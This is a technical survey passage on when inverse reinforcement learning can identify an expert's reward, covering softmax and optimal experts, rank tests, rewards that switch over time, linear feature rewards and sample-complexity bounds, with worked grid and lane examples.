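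*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper by Kim, Shiragur, Garg and Ermon, studies softmax experts in environments with deterministic transitions. Without discounting, such an expert follows a path with probability proportional to exp(total reward / λ). The ratio of two paths' probabilities gives the difference between their total rewards, so the policy determines the total reward of every path from the starting state, up to an additive constant.

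Recovering individual rewards from totals requires enough different paths. Each path gives one row of a matrix, which counts how often the path uses each state-action pair. The rewards are identifiable up to a constant if this matrix has rank nk, the number of unknown rewards.

The paper turns this into a condition on a graph. The nodes are state-action pairs, and an arrow runs from one pair to another if the second can directly follow the first. If there is a starting pair from which the expert can reach every pair in exactly T₀ moves, any horizon of at least 2T₀ moves is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. If the graph is strongly connected, meaning that every pair can eventually lead to every other, the condition is also necessary, so without such a T₀ no horizon is long enough.

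For strongly connected graphs, T₀ exists exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The checkerboard grid of Gleave and Toyer fails this condition because all its cycles have even length. All paths from a given cell are on white cells at the same steps, so a bonus for white cells adds the same amount to every path's total. A strongly connected graph is aperiodic if the expert can stay put in at least one state. Kim and co-authors therefore advise neuroscientists inferring what a mouse values in a maze to let it stand still. An existing algorithm for finding the period of a graph checks aperiodicity in time proportional to the number of arrows.

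The argument doesn't extend directly to random transitions. A common mistake is to multiply exp(total reward / λ) by the transition probabilities and treat the result as the probability of a path. The 2021 paper gives a counterexample in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The formula gives paths through that state a higher probability, but the expert can't influence the path and so chooses actions uniformly, as it would under a constant reward.

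### Full access and full action rank

Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to a known reward for the final state. Their proof starts at the last step. If there is no final reward, the last step gives

r(s, a) = λ log π_H(a | s) + v(s),

where v(s) is the value of state s at that step. Once v is known, so is the reward, which leaves only n unknowns instead of nk.

Earlier steps supply equations for v. At each step h and for every action a,

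V_h(s) = r(s, a) − λ log π_h(a | s) + γ E[V_{h+1}(s′)].

This holds for any action, so one can pick a sequence of actions in advance and substitute the equation into itself from the first step to the last. Each sequence gives one equation, which sets V_1(s0), the value of the starting state, equal to known terms plus a weighted sum of the entries of v. Each state's weight is the expected discounted number of visits to it under the chosen actions.

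Cao and colleagues use two conditions:

- *Full access* at horizon H means that the expert can be in any of the n states at the last step.
- *Full action rank* means that the action sequences produce n linearly independent vectors of expected visits.

If full access and full action rank both hold, the policy identifies a time-constant reward up to an additive constant, provided such a reward exists. The additive constant is undetermined because V_1(s0) is unknown. With full access but without full action rank, more than a constant remains undetermined. Full access at the given horizon or a later one has also been proved necessary. For example, if the expert can never return to the starting state, a bonus there affects no decision.

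In the two-step environment with η = 0.1, choosing a1 first gives 1.6 expected visits to s0 and 0.4 to s1, and choosing a2 first gives 1.5 and 0.5. These vectors are linearly independent, but they become parallel as η approaches zero. Identification therefore fails at η = 0 and is imprecise when η is close to zero, because computing V − z requires dividing by η.

An example by Cao and colleagues has three states. From A the expert can go to B or C, B leads only to A, and C leads only to B. With seven steps and no discounting, three of the possible paths have these visit counts:

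| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

No row is a linear combination of the other two, so the rank is 3. Since paths of this length can also end in any state, the policy identifies the reward up to a constant.

The horizon of seven comes from a general guarantee for deterministic transitions. If two cycles through the starting state have lengths R and R′ with no common factor, and every state is at most d moves from the starting state, then a horizon of d + RR′ is enough. Here the cycles have lengths 2 and 3, and d is 1. If the expert can stay in the starting state, a horizon of d + 1 is enough. For a 5×5 grid with a "stay" action and a start in the corner, that horizon is nine. The guarantees extend to random transitions if each state has enough actions, in the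 same sense as for state-only rewards.

In the three-state example, five steps would be enough, since the visit counts (3,2,0), (2,2,1) and (2,1,2) also have rank 3. Four steps are too few, even though a four-step path can end in any state, because every four-step path visits A exactly twice. Raising the reward of A by any amount therefore leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged.

The same environment shows that a reward that is constant over time can be identifiable where a state-only reward isn't. With an infinite horizon, the expert's policy doesn't link A to B or C, because no state offers a choice between A and another state, so the state-only feasible set has two dimensions. Over five steps, the expert's choice between B and C changes with time, and these changes provide the missing information even if the reward may depend on the action.

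This extra information requires more data. Cao and colleagues note that a single long trajectory is enough to estimate a policy that never changes, while a finite horizon requires many separate trajectories because each step has its own policy.

### A polynomial-time test

Checking full action rank directly means listing action sequences, whose number grows exponentially with the horizon. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, replace the list with one linear system. The unknowns are the constant reward and the values V_h(s) at every step. The equations are

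r(s, a) − V_h(s) + γ E[V_{h+1}(s′)] = λ log π_h(a | s),

one for each action in each state that the expert can reach at step h. The policy fits some constant reward exactly when the system has a solution.

One can test identifiability by setting the right-hand side to zero, solving the system and keeping only the reward part of each solution. These are the changes to the reward that leave the policy the same. Adding a constant is always one of them, so the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if they form a one-dimensional space. The test uses only the environment, not the policy, and takes polynomial time.

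A 5×5 grid with 4 actions and 15 steps gives at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns, whereas the list for full action rank has about 268 million sequences. The test also covers cases that the two theorems of Cao and colleagues leave undecided, where full access fails at the given horizon but holds at a later one.

Shehab and colleagues also distinguish several ways in which two rewards can be equivalent, from the weakest to the strongest:

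- *Policy equivalence*: the rewards lead to the same softmax behaviour in all states the expert can reach.
- *Weak trajectory equivalence*: the total rewards of all paths from the same starting state differ by the same constant, which may depend on the starting state.
- *Strong trajectory equivalence*: that constant is the same for all starting states.
- *State-action equivalence*: the rewards themselves differ by a constant.

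Each of these equivalences implies the ones above it, but not the ones below. In the environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability, a bonus in one state gives a policy-equivalent reward but changes the totals of some paths and not others. On the checkerboard, a bonus of 1 for white cells gives weak trajectory equivalence. Over five steps, paths that start on white include three bonuses and those that start on black include two, so strong trajectory equivalence fails if both starts are possible. If every path starts on white, it holds, but the rewards still aren't state-action equivalent.

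Policy equivalence is enough for imitation in the same environment, while transfer to arbitrary new environments requires state-action equivalence.

Shehab and colleagues tried the test on three layouts of the 5×5 grid, with 15 steps and one starting cell. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Each action succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is.

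- **Open grid.** The reward is identifiable up to a constant from every starting cell. It no longer is if the agent can never stay in the same cell, which turns the grid into a checkerboard.
- **Blocked strip.** The agent can leave a strip of cells but can't enter it from outside. If it starts inside, the feasible set has more than one dimension, and the additional freedom concerns the rewards in the strip.
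- **One-way column.** A wall forces the agent to move upwards along the left edge. If it starts in the bottom left corner, the rewards along that edge are not identifiable.

The last two layouts show that identifiability depends on the starting cell as well as the map. An experimenter who can choose where demonstrations begin can run the test for each candidate starting cell before collecting data. Shehab and colleagues show that restricting the reward to known features, as linear reward classes do, can restore identifiability in the layout with the one-way column.

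### A thin wedge for an optimal expert

Now suppose that the expert in the two-step environment is optimal and plays a1 first and a2 second. At the second step, a2 must be at least as good as a1, so y ≥ x. At the first step, a1 must be at least as good as a2:

x + (1/2 + η)y + (1/2 − η)z ≥ y + (1/2)y + (1/2)z.

Together these conditions amount to

η(y − z) ≥ y − x ≥ 0.

The expert gives up y − x at the first step for a better chance of returning to s0. With rewards in [−1, 1], this is worth at most 2|η|, so x and y must be almost equal when η is small. The feasible set is then a thin wedge. For positive η, it takes up a fraction η/6 of the box of possible rewards, or 1% at η = 0.06. At η = 0, it shrinks to the two-dimensional set with x = y.

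Even a thin feasible set can change position with the sign of η. Feasible rewards must satisfy y ≥ z if η is positive and z ≥ y if η is negative. The reward x = y = 1, z = −1 is feasible for every positive η. For negative η, the nearest feasible reward is zero everywhere, at distance 1. So the Hausdorff distance between the two sets is 1, the maximum, even if η is 0.001 and its estimate is −0.001.

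If the reward could change over time, a small correction to the first step's rewards would compensate for the error. For η = 0.01 and an estimate of −0.01, the distance would be only 0.02. A constant reward doesn't allow this correction, because raising x at the first step also raises it at the second, where a1 must not be better than a2.

The instability arises because the expert changes action between the two steps. If the expert took a1 at both steps, the same error in η would move the set of constant rewards by only 0.02, since a slightly larger gap between x and y would satisfy both steps. Even when the expert changes action, the set moves smoothly as long as η keeps its sign. For instance, changing η from 0.3 to 0.2 moves the set by 0.11.

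The stability guarantee that β-strict separability provides for state-only rewards also holds for constant rewards. In this example, the largest possible β is about |η|, so the guarantee no longer applies where the jump occurs.

Metelli and colleagues used an environment of this kind in 2023 to show that constant rewards break Lipschitz continuity, but the expert in their main text isn't optimal for the rewards given there. Those rewards are 1 for a1, 1 − ε/6 for a2 and 1/2 for s1, and the expert plays a1 and then a2, although a1 is better at the last step. The derivation in their appendix swaps the two actions and replaces ε/6 with ε/12. In the notation used here, that means η = ε/4, x = 1 − ε/12, y = 1 and z = 1/2, and the condition holds because ε/8 ≥ ε/12 ≥ 0. Swapping the actions alone would not satisfy the condition, since ε/6 is larger than ε/8.

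If the estimate of η is −ε/4, y can be at most z. The closest such reward has y = z = 3/4, so the distance is at least 1/4, as stated. This bound is valid, but choosing z = −1 instead of 1/2 raises it to 1.

### Rewards that switch a few times

Goals sometimes change during a task. An animal may explore until it is thirsty, then head for water, and later return home. Allowing a different reward at every step would bring back all the ambiguity of time-varying rewards. A compromise is to let the reward switch only a few times and keep it constant between switches.

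The class of rewards with at most m switches is harder to work with than the classes so far, because averaging two rewards in the class can give a reward outside it. For example, when m = 1, averaging a reward that switches at step 3 with one that switches at step 5 usually gives a reward with two switches. For a softmax expert, the feasible set is therefore a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of switching times, and many of these pieces may be empty.

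Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, look for a reward that explains a softmax expert with as few switches as possible. They minimize the number of steps at which the difference r_{h+1} − r_h between successive rewards is nonzero, subject to the linear equations that the policy imposes. For an optimal expert the problem would be trivial, because the zero reward never switches. Such sparsity problems are hard in general, but this one can be solved exactly in polynomial time.

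The algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. Find the longest interval ending at the last step in which one constant reward explains the policy. Each candidate interval requires solving a linear system, and a bisection search over the starting step keeps the number of candidates small.
2. Record that reward and the value function at the start of the interval.
3. Treat this value function as the final reward for the steps before it, and repeat until the first step is covered.

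Making each interval as long as possible could be a mistake if the reward chosen for a later interval made an earlier one harder to explain. It doesn't, because whether a constant reward fits an interval does not depend on the value function at its end. Suppose a reward fits with one such function, and another function differs from it by δ(s). Adding the shaping term δ(s) − γE[δ(s′)] to the reward at every step of the interval makes it fit the other function, and the reward stays constant. (The printed proof changes the reward only at the last step of the interval, which would make it vary over time. Applying the shaping term at every step repairs the proof.)

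The algorithm extends the last interval as far back as possible, so no other solution can have an earlier last switch. A constant reward that fits an interval also fits every shorter interval inside it, so the same holds for the second-to-last switch, and so on. Therefore, no other solution can cover more steps with the same number of intervals or reach the first step with fewer switches.

The minimum number of switches can be smaller than the true number. In the two-step environment with η ≠ 0, every pair of action frequencies fits some constant reward if rewards are unbounded. The algorithm would therefore find no switch even if the reward had changed completely between the steps. Longer horizons and more actions add the equations that make a switch detectable.

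When the frequencies are estimated, noise alone can prevent a constant reward from satisfying the equations exactly, so requiring an exact fit would produce spurious switches. Shehab and colleagues therefore allow each log frequency to deviate from its estimate by a tolerance derived from Hoeffding's inequality. If the true log frequencies all lie within this tolerance, the true reward remains feasible, so the algorithm can't find more switches than the true reward has.

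The experiment used a 5×5 grid with five actions, including staying put, and 50 steps. The true reward switched five times at random steps. Each switch added a random amount to every entry of the reward, at most 0.1 for the smallest change and at most 0.4 for the largest. The table shows averages over ten reward functions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the recovered intervals match the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 on average for random intervals.

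| Trajectories | Adjusted Rand index | Switches found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.881 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 400,000 | 0.566 | 2.0 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

The method is exact when the policy is known, but it needs a very large amount of data for a 25-cell grid, mostly because of the tolerance. If visits are spread evenly over the cells, 200,000 trajectories provide 8,000 observed choices per cell and step. For an action that the expert takes 20% of the time, the tolerance on the log frequency is then about 0.14, which is large enough to hide a switch that changes each reward by at most 0.1. With 8 million trajectories, the tolerance falls to about 0.02.

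Larger changes in the reward would be easier to detect. A confidence level below the 99.99% used here would narrow the tolerance, but could lead the method to find switches that never happened. The method also assumes switches happen at the same step in every trajectory. If the animal's goal changes when it drinks rather than at a fixed time, the reward depends on the animal's history and needs a finite-state machine to represent it.

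## Rewards that are linear in known features

State-only and time-constant rewards still have an unknown entry for every state or every state-action pair. In a large environment there are too many entries to estimate one by one, so researchers often decide in advance which few quantities may matter to the expert. The reward is then

r(s, a) = w·f(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + … + w_d f_d(s, a),

where f(s, a) is now a vector of d known features and w is a vector of d unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give driving as an example. One feature could indicate a collision and another the middle lane, and the weights describe how the driver trades them off.

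One of their experiments uses a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks, with one feature per block that equals 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere. An unrestricted reward has a separate value for each cell and each of the four actions, or 65,536 values in total, while the linear reward has 64 weights.

Some of the earlier classes are special cases. One feature per state gives all state-only rewards, and one per state-action pair gives all rewards r(s, a). A linear class can therefore be as unstable as the first or as stable as the second. In the two-outcome example, take a single feature that is 1 in s+, −1 in s− and 0 elsewhere. The feasibility condition is 2(p − 1/2)w₁ ≥ 0, which has the familiar jump at p = 1/2. Now add a second feature that is 1 for action a1 and 0 elsewhere. The condition becomes

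w₂ + 2(p − 1/2)w₁ ≥ 0,

and the jump disappears, because a small change in w₂ can offset an error in p. With weights in [−1, 1], the distance between the feasible sets for p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 falls from 1 to 0.33. For unrestricted rewards it is 0.18.

### Feature expectations and the cone of weights

Abbeel and Ng summarise a policy π by its feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature:

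μ(π) = E[f(s₀, a₀) + γf(s₁, a₁) + γ²f(s₂, a₂) + …].

Because the reward is linear, the expected total reward of π is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good under every reward in the class. If the expert is optimal, the weights must satisfy

w·(μ(expert) − μ(π)) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

As with state-only rewards, these inequalities define a cone, here in the d dimensions of the weights.

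Geometrically, the cone depends on where the expert lies in the set of possible vectors μ(π). This set is convex because an agent can choose between two policies at random at the start and keep to that choice, which gives feature expectations on the line segment between theirs. The set is the projection of the polytope of occupancy measures onto d dimensions. In the full polytope, a deterministic expert is at a corner, and some nonzero reward always points outwards from a corner. The projection can move this corner into the interior of the projected set, where no direction points outwards, so the only feasible rewards are those that give every policy the same total.

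Checking every policy is unnecessary, since it is enough to consider agents who deviate once. Let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations of an agent who takes action a in state s and then follows the expert. The expert is optimal in every state exactly when

w·(μ(s, expert's action) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and action b.

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits this form to Ng and Russell and calls the resulting set the behavioural equivalence class of the policy. A single demonstration gives inequalities only for the states it visits, so it leaves a larger cone. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the idea to other kinds of feedback. For example, if a person prefers one trajectory to another, the difference between the trajectories' total features defines one more half-space.

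Abbeel and Ng's grid has 49,152 of these inequalities for only 64 weights, so the inequalities can easily conflict.

### When only the zero reward is left

Suppose a driver on a three-lane road chooses a lane once, and the reward is w times the only feature, the lane's position, which is −1 for left, 0 for middle and 1 for right. If the driver picks the middle lane, that lane must be at least as good as the right lane, so 0 ≥ w, and at least as good as the left lane, so 0 ≥ −w. Only w = 0 satisfies both. An unrestricted reward could assign the middle lane the highest value, but a reward that is linear in position ranks an outer lane highest unless it ignores position.

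In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues stated a general version of this collapse in which the weights can differ between time steps. At each step, they collect the feature vectors of the actions the expert takes, over all the states it may be in, and those of the actions it rejects. They state that if no hyperplane separates the two collections at any step, the feasible set contains only the zero reward.

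The argument works backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters. The weights must therefore give the expert's actions at least as much reward there as the rejected ones. If only zero weights satisfy this condition, the reward at the last step is zero. The step before is then effectively the last, and the same argument applies to it.

As stated, however, the proposition is too broad. Take a one-step task with two states and one feature. In the first state the expert's action has feature value 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2. In the second they have 0.8 and 0.6. Any positive weight explains the expert. But the pooled values are 0.4 and 0.8 for the expert's actions and 0.2 and 0.6 for the others, and no single threshold separates them, so the proposition wrongly predicts a collapse. The expert only ever chooses between actions in the same state. The correct condition is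 therefore that no nonzero w satisfies

w·(f(s, expert's action) − f(s, b)) ≥ 0

for all states the expert may be in and all actions b. This agrees with the characterisation of the feasible set that Lazzati and colleagues derive just before their proof, and with pooling when there is only one state, as in the lane example. Their own example of a collapse also survives the correction. It has two states in which the feature marks the expert's action in one and the rejected action in the other, so that one state requires w ≥ 0 and the other w ≤ 0.

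A constant feature prevents the collapse to zero, but it adds only constant rewards, which fit any optimal expert. A feature relevant to the choice can add nontrivial rewards. In the lane example, suppose a second feature is 1 in both outer lanes and 0 in the middle. The middle lane is then optimal whenever w₂ ≤ −|w₁|, which covers a quarter of the plane of weights. A collapse is thus often a sign of a missing feature. With an optimal expert, this sign is easy to miss because the feasible set still contains the zero reward, which an algorithm can return.

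### Softmax experts and exact identification

The softmax model makes the same problem visible. If the driver's only feature is the lane position, the frequencies of the left, middle and right lanes are proportional to exp(−w/λ), 1 and exp(w/λ), so the middle lane's share is at most a third. If the driver uses the middle lane more often than that, no weight fits and the feasible set is empty.

With the second feature and λ = 1, two log-odds determine two weights:

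log(left/middle) = −w₁ + w₂ and log(right/middle) = w₁ + w₂.

A driver who takes the three lanes 20%, 60% and 20% of the time has w₁ = 0 and w₂ = −1.10. Within this class, the reward has no free constant, because both features are zero in the middle lane and that lane's reward must therefore be zero. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behaviour, so a driver whose true reward is higher by 5 in every lane behaves identically, and the method returns the same weights. The assumption about the features sets the zero point, much as Kang's anchor action does.

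Shehab and colleagues (2024) give the general rule for softmax experts. The feasible set in the linear class contains every reward that fits the policy and is a linear combination of the features. It is empty if no such combination explains the policy.

The same idea applies to uniqueness. Two feasible rewards differ by a change that leaves the policy the same, and if both are linear in the features, so is their difference. A non-empty feasible set therefore has the same dimension as the overlap between the span and the space K of all policy-preserving changes. K always contains the constants. If the span does too, the reward can be identified at best up to a constant. Otherwise, the overlap may contain only zero, in which case the reward is identified exactly.

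Shehab and colleagues illustrate this using the 5×5 grid with the one-way column, where the rewards along the left edge were not identifiable. They add two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station. Each feature is minus the distance to one landmark, counted in steps along rows and columns. No linear combination of these features changes the rewards on the left edge alone, so restricting the reward to such combinations removes that ambiguity.

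The reward is identifiable exactly in three of the four landmark placements tested, and up to a constant in the fourth. The constant cannot be identified when some combination of the two distances is the same in every cell. For two distinct landmarks in this grid, that happens only when they are in opposite corners, where the distances always add up to 8. Raising both weights equally then changes every reward by the same amount, so behaviour identifies the difference between the weights but not their levels. An experimenter who wants to know how much the agent values each landmark should avoid this placement.

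*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the freedom left in the weights using the curvature of the best achievable value, including entropy bonuses, as a function of the weights. The gradient of this function is the vector of feature expectations, so the curvature measures how fast the expert's behaviour changes with the weights. Two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when the curvature is zero in the direction of their difference. Checking the curvature at one weight vector is enough, even when the weights being compared are far from it.

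Curvature also determines how precisely w can be estimated. In the lane example with one feature and λ = 1, it equals the variance of the lane position. For a driver with w = 0, who uses all lanes equally, the variance is 2/3, and about 150 observed choices give w with a standard error of 0.1. A driver with w = 3 takes the right lane 95% of the time, so the variance drops to 0.054 and the same precision requires about 1,850 choices. Strong preferences are harder to measure because the driver rarely leaves their favourite lane.

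### Two experts in different environments

When one expert leaves too much freedom, a second expert with the same reward can remove some of it. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that needs only the environments and the discount factors. For two softmax experts with value functions v₁ and v₂, the reward must equal both

λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] and λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

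Setting these equal gives nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values. For each action a, the matrix of this system has a block of rows

(I − γ₁P₁ₐ, I − γ₂P₂ₐ),

where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ contain the next-state probabilities of a in the two environments, and a change of sign in the second part doesn't affect the rank. One direction always remains free, since adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions by constants. The highest possible rank is therefore 2n − 1, and Rolland and colleagues prove that the experts identify an unrestricted reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix has this rank.

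For a linear reward, the weights become d further unknowns, and new rows require the reward computed from the first expert to equal w·f(s, a). Each action now contributes the two blocks

(I − γ₁P₁ₐ, I − γ₂P₂ₐ, 0) and (I − γ₁P₁ₐ, 0, Fₐ),

where Fₐ lists the features of action a in every state. If the features are linearly independent and their span contains the constants, a rank of 2n + d − 1 is necessary and sufficient for identification up to a constant. If the span doesn't contain the constants, a rank of 2n + d identifies the reward exactly. The required rank is higher than before, but the matrix also has twice as many rows, and the condition is easier to satisfy because the features rule out most of the changes that would otherwise remain possible.

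Features matter most when observing more experts doesn't help, for example when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what the agent does. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous, and their negative result for unrestricted rewards holds even if the variable evolves differently in each expert's environment.

Their experiments include an investment model from finance. A firm chooses how much to invest, and its state consists of its capital and its exogenous productivity, each with 20 possible levels. The two environments differ only in how strongly productivity fluctuates.

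| Environment | States | Reward class | Rank | Rank required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random transitions, 5 actions | 18 | Unrestricted | 35 | 35 |
| Investment model | 400 | Unrestricted | 552 | 799 |
| Investment model | 400 | Three features | 803 | 803 |

The result in the first row held for all 100 random draws. In the second row, there are 800 unknowns and the rank is 552, so the feasible set has 248 dimensions. Bonuses for the 20 productivity levels account for only 20 of these. Potential shaping with a function of capital adds 19 more, because capital responds to investment in the same way in both environments. The rest presumably arise because the two productivity processes are so similar.

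The three features are the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, and the true weights are 1, 1 and −1. Restricting the reward to combinations of these features eliminates all 248 dimensions of the feasible set. No combination rewards productivity alone, so the restriction amounts to assuming that productivity affects the reward only through output. The data could not have confirmed this assumption, but it is easy to defend here because it comes from accounting.

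An unidentified reward can still predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the first two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment if and only if observing a third expert there would not narrow the feasible set. The investment model meets this condition for a third environment with much larger fluctuations. A grid world with an exogenous wind that pushes the agent one extra step also meets it once the learner has observed four experts with different wind distributions. Further experts did not narrow the feasible set in that grid, and rewards fitted to the four led to optimal behaviour under other wind distributions. Features therefore matter less when the new environment differs from the old ones only in such ways.

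Estimated transition probabilities make the rank test unreliable, since small random errors usually give a matrix full rank even when the true matrix lacks it. Rolland and colleagues therefore add a margin to the unrestricted test. If every estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the second smallest singular value of the matrix built from these estimates must exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.025.

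### Few weights, many samples

With only d unknown weights, the number of demonstrations needed for imitation depends on d rather than on the number of states. Abbeel and Ng show that a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's loses at most ε in value, for any true weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all policies found so far by the largest margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε.

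The number of expert trajectories that is enough for this guarantee is

2d log(2d/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

For 10 features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible total reward) and 95% confidence, that makes about 12,000 trajectories, regardless of the number of states. But Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm doesn't necessarily recover the expert's reward. It needs only the feature expectations, which are averages, so a few unusual choices in rare states hardly affect them.

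The feasible set is far more sensitive to such choices. Lazzati and colleagues study it in linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are linear in the features as well as the reward:

P(s′ | s, a) = f(s, a)·m(s′), for some unknown vector m(s′) for each next state.

This strong assumption makes every policy's Q-function linear in the features, and under it ordinary reinforcement learning needs a number of samples that depends on d but not on n. Lazzati and colleagues prove that the number of expert samples needed to learn the feasible set still grows in proportion to n, even if the expert is deterministic and the learner can query it in any state.

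Their proof needs only one weight, w, on a feature that is 1 for action a1 and 0 for action a2. The problem has n equally likely starting states, these two actions and a single step. If the expert takes a1 in every state, every w from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes a2 in just one state, that state requires w ≤ 0 while the others require w ≥ 0, so only w = 0 is feasible. The distance between these two feasible sets is 1. A learner who queries m different states at random finds the exceptional state with probability m/n, so the learner must query about 95% of the states to be 95% sure of the right set.

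The linear structure doesn't help because it describes the environment and the reward but not the expert's policy, which the learner doesn't know. The result also holds for any class of environments that contains all linear MDPs. Lazzati and colleagues argued in 2025 that it holds for linear mixture MDPs too, which use a different way of describing transitions with few parameters.

The 2025 paper also extends the lower bound to experts who may fall short of the best possible total by up to a known amount U, but this version is weaker. In the same example, with U between 1/n and (n − 1)/n, the feasible weights run from −U to 1 for the expert who always takes a1, and from −Un/(n − 1) to 1 for the one with a single exception. The sets differ by only U/(n − 1), which is about 0.0001 when U = 0.1 and there are 1,000 states. The proof therefore shows that the learner must query nearly every state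 only if it needs an accuracy finer than this difference. At ordinary accuracies, a small allowance for mistakes removes the obstacle in this example, just as it removed the jump for state-only rewards.

An assumption about the expert's policy can also help. Lazzati and colleagues (2024) first assumed that each action's features change smoothly from state to state. The same proof shows that this isn't enough, because it doesn't restrict how the expert's choice in one state relates to its choice in the next. They then assumed that the features of the expert's chosen action change by at most L times the distance between states. If different actions in a state have features more than Δ apart, knowing the expert's action in one state reveals its action in all states within Δ/(2L).

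For states on a line of length 1 with L = 1 and Δ = 0.1, ten well-placed queries reveal the whole policy. The number of queries needed grows quickly in more dimensions, and it is unbounded if actions can have almost identical features. Lazzati and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because the learner still has to recover the policy exactly.

If the expert's policy is known from the start, the dependence on n disappears. The learner then only has to explore the environment, and the number of episodes that is enough is of order

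H⁵d(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The distance between two rewards here is the largest expected total difference that any policy could encounter, rescaled when the weights are large, so errors in nearly unreachable states count for little.

As with bounded, unrestricted rewards, the proof corrects the reward to compensate for errors in the expected next value. For state-only rewards, the correction fell outside the class. In a linear MDP, the true and estimated expectations are both linear in the features, so the corrected reward is too. The one-feature version of the two-outcome example can jump because it isn't a linear MDP. Its two actions have identical features in s0 but different transition probabilities.

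The stated rate is accurate only for very small ε, because the full bound in the proof has a second term of order H⁶d^4.5 log⁴(1/δ)/ε. With 10 features, 10 steps and 95% confidence, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this term is larger than the first until ε falls to about 0.000005. A different exploration routine gives a bound of order H⁶d³log(1/δ)/ε², which has no such term and is smaller at moderate accuracies. Neither algorithm is practical as it stands, because each outputs an infinite set of rewards.

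### Features that are not known in advance

Everything so far depends on someone choosing the right features. When the reward changes over time, the features can sometimes be learned from the data. Shehab and colleagues (2025) also consider a softmax expert whose features stay the same while their weights change from step to step. An example is an animal whose interest in water and in going home varies over time.

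The rewards of all steps can be written as the columns of a matrix. If every column is a linear combination of the same K features, the matrix has rank at most K. To find the smallest set of features that explains the policy, one therefore minimises the rank subject to the linear equations the policy imposes. This would be pointless for an optimal expert, because the zero reward makes every policy optimal and has rank zero.

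In a 5×5 grid with five actions and 50 steps, a time-varying reward has 6,250 entries. Two unknown features and their weights have 350 entries in total, while the policy gives up to 5,000 equations. Assuming that the reward is linear in two features is therefore a strong restriction, even when the features are not specified.

Like rewards with few switches, rewards of low rank don't form a convex class, since averaging two rewards with K features each can produce one with 2K. Rank minimisation is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This problem is convex, and its solution usually has low rank, though not always the lowest possible.

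The method recovers only the space the features span, because any invertible mixture of the features, with the weights adjusted to match, gives the same rewards. The reward itself may not be unique either. With a single time step, every nonzero reward has rank one, so rank doesn't distinguish between them. The method needs weights that vary over a long enough period.

The experiment had one feature for the home cell and one for the water cell, with weights that followed a random walk. After the researchers aligned the recovered space with the true features, the two recovered maps matched the true ones. This shows the method found the right space, but the alignment used the true features, which would be unknown in practice.

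A transfer test avoids that problem because it uses only the rewards. The researchers learned rewards from the exact policy in the open grid, then used them to compute new policies in two altered grids. One grid had added walls, and the other had "sticky" cells that usually hold the agent in place. The table shows the log-likelihood each policy assigns to the true expert's trajectories in those grids, where values closer to zero are better.

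| Source of the policy | Walls | Sticky cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Dynamic IRL | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Open-grid policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

Dynamic IRL, an earlier method, assumes that the weights follow a random walk, which was correct here. The maximum-entropy method was given the true features but had to use the same weights at every step. In the grid with walls, both methods did worse than keeping the old policy. For the maximum-entropy method, having the true features didn't make up for the wrong assumption that the weights stay constant. The low-rank reward was learned without any given features and came close to the true reward in both grids.

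## Rewards that must favour the expert's action by a margin

The margin requires the expert's action to beat the alternatives by at least a fixed amount β > 0. Researchers impose it to exclude the zero reward and any other reward under which all actions are equally good.

### Two definitions

An action's gap is the amount by which it falls short of the expert's action. This is the ζ of the explicit form, and in the two-outcome example a2 has gap D. Under the strict definition, every action the expert never takes must have a gap of at least β, so the example requires D ≥ β. Each requirement is a linear inequality, so the feasible set is a convex polyhedron. For unbounded rewards with no other restriction, it is the wedge described earlier, except that the minimum value of each ζ is β instead of zero.

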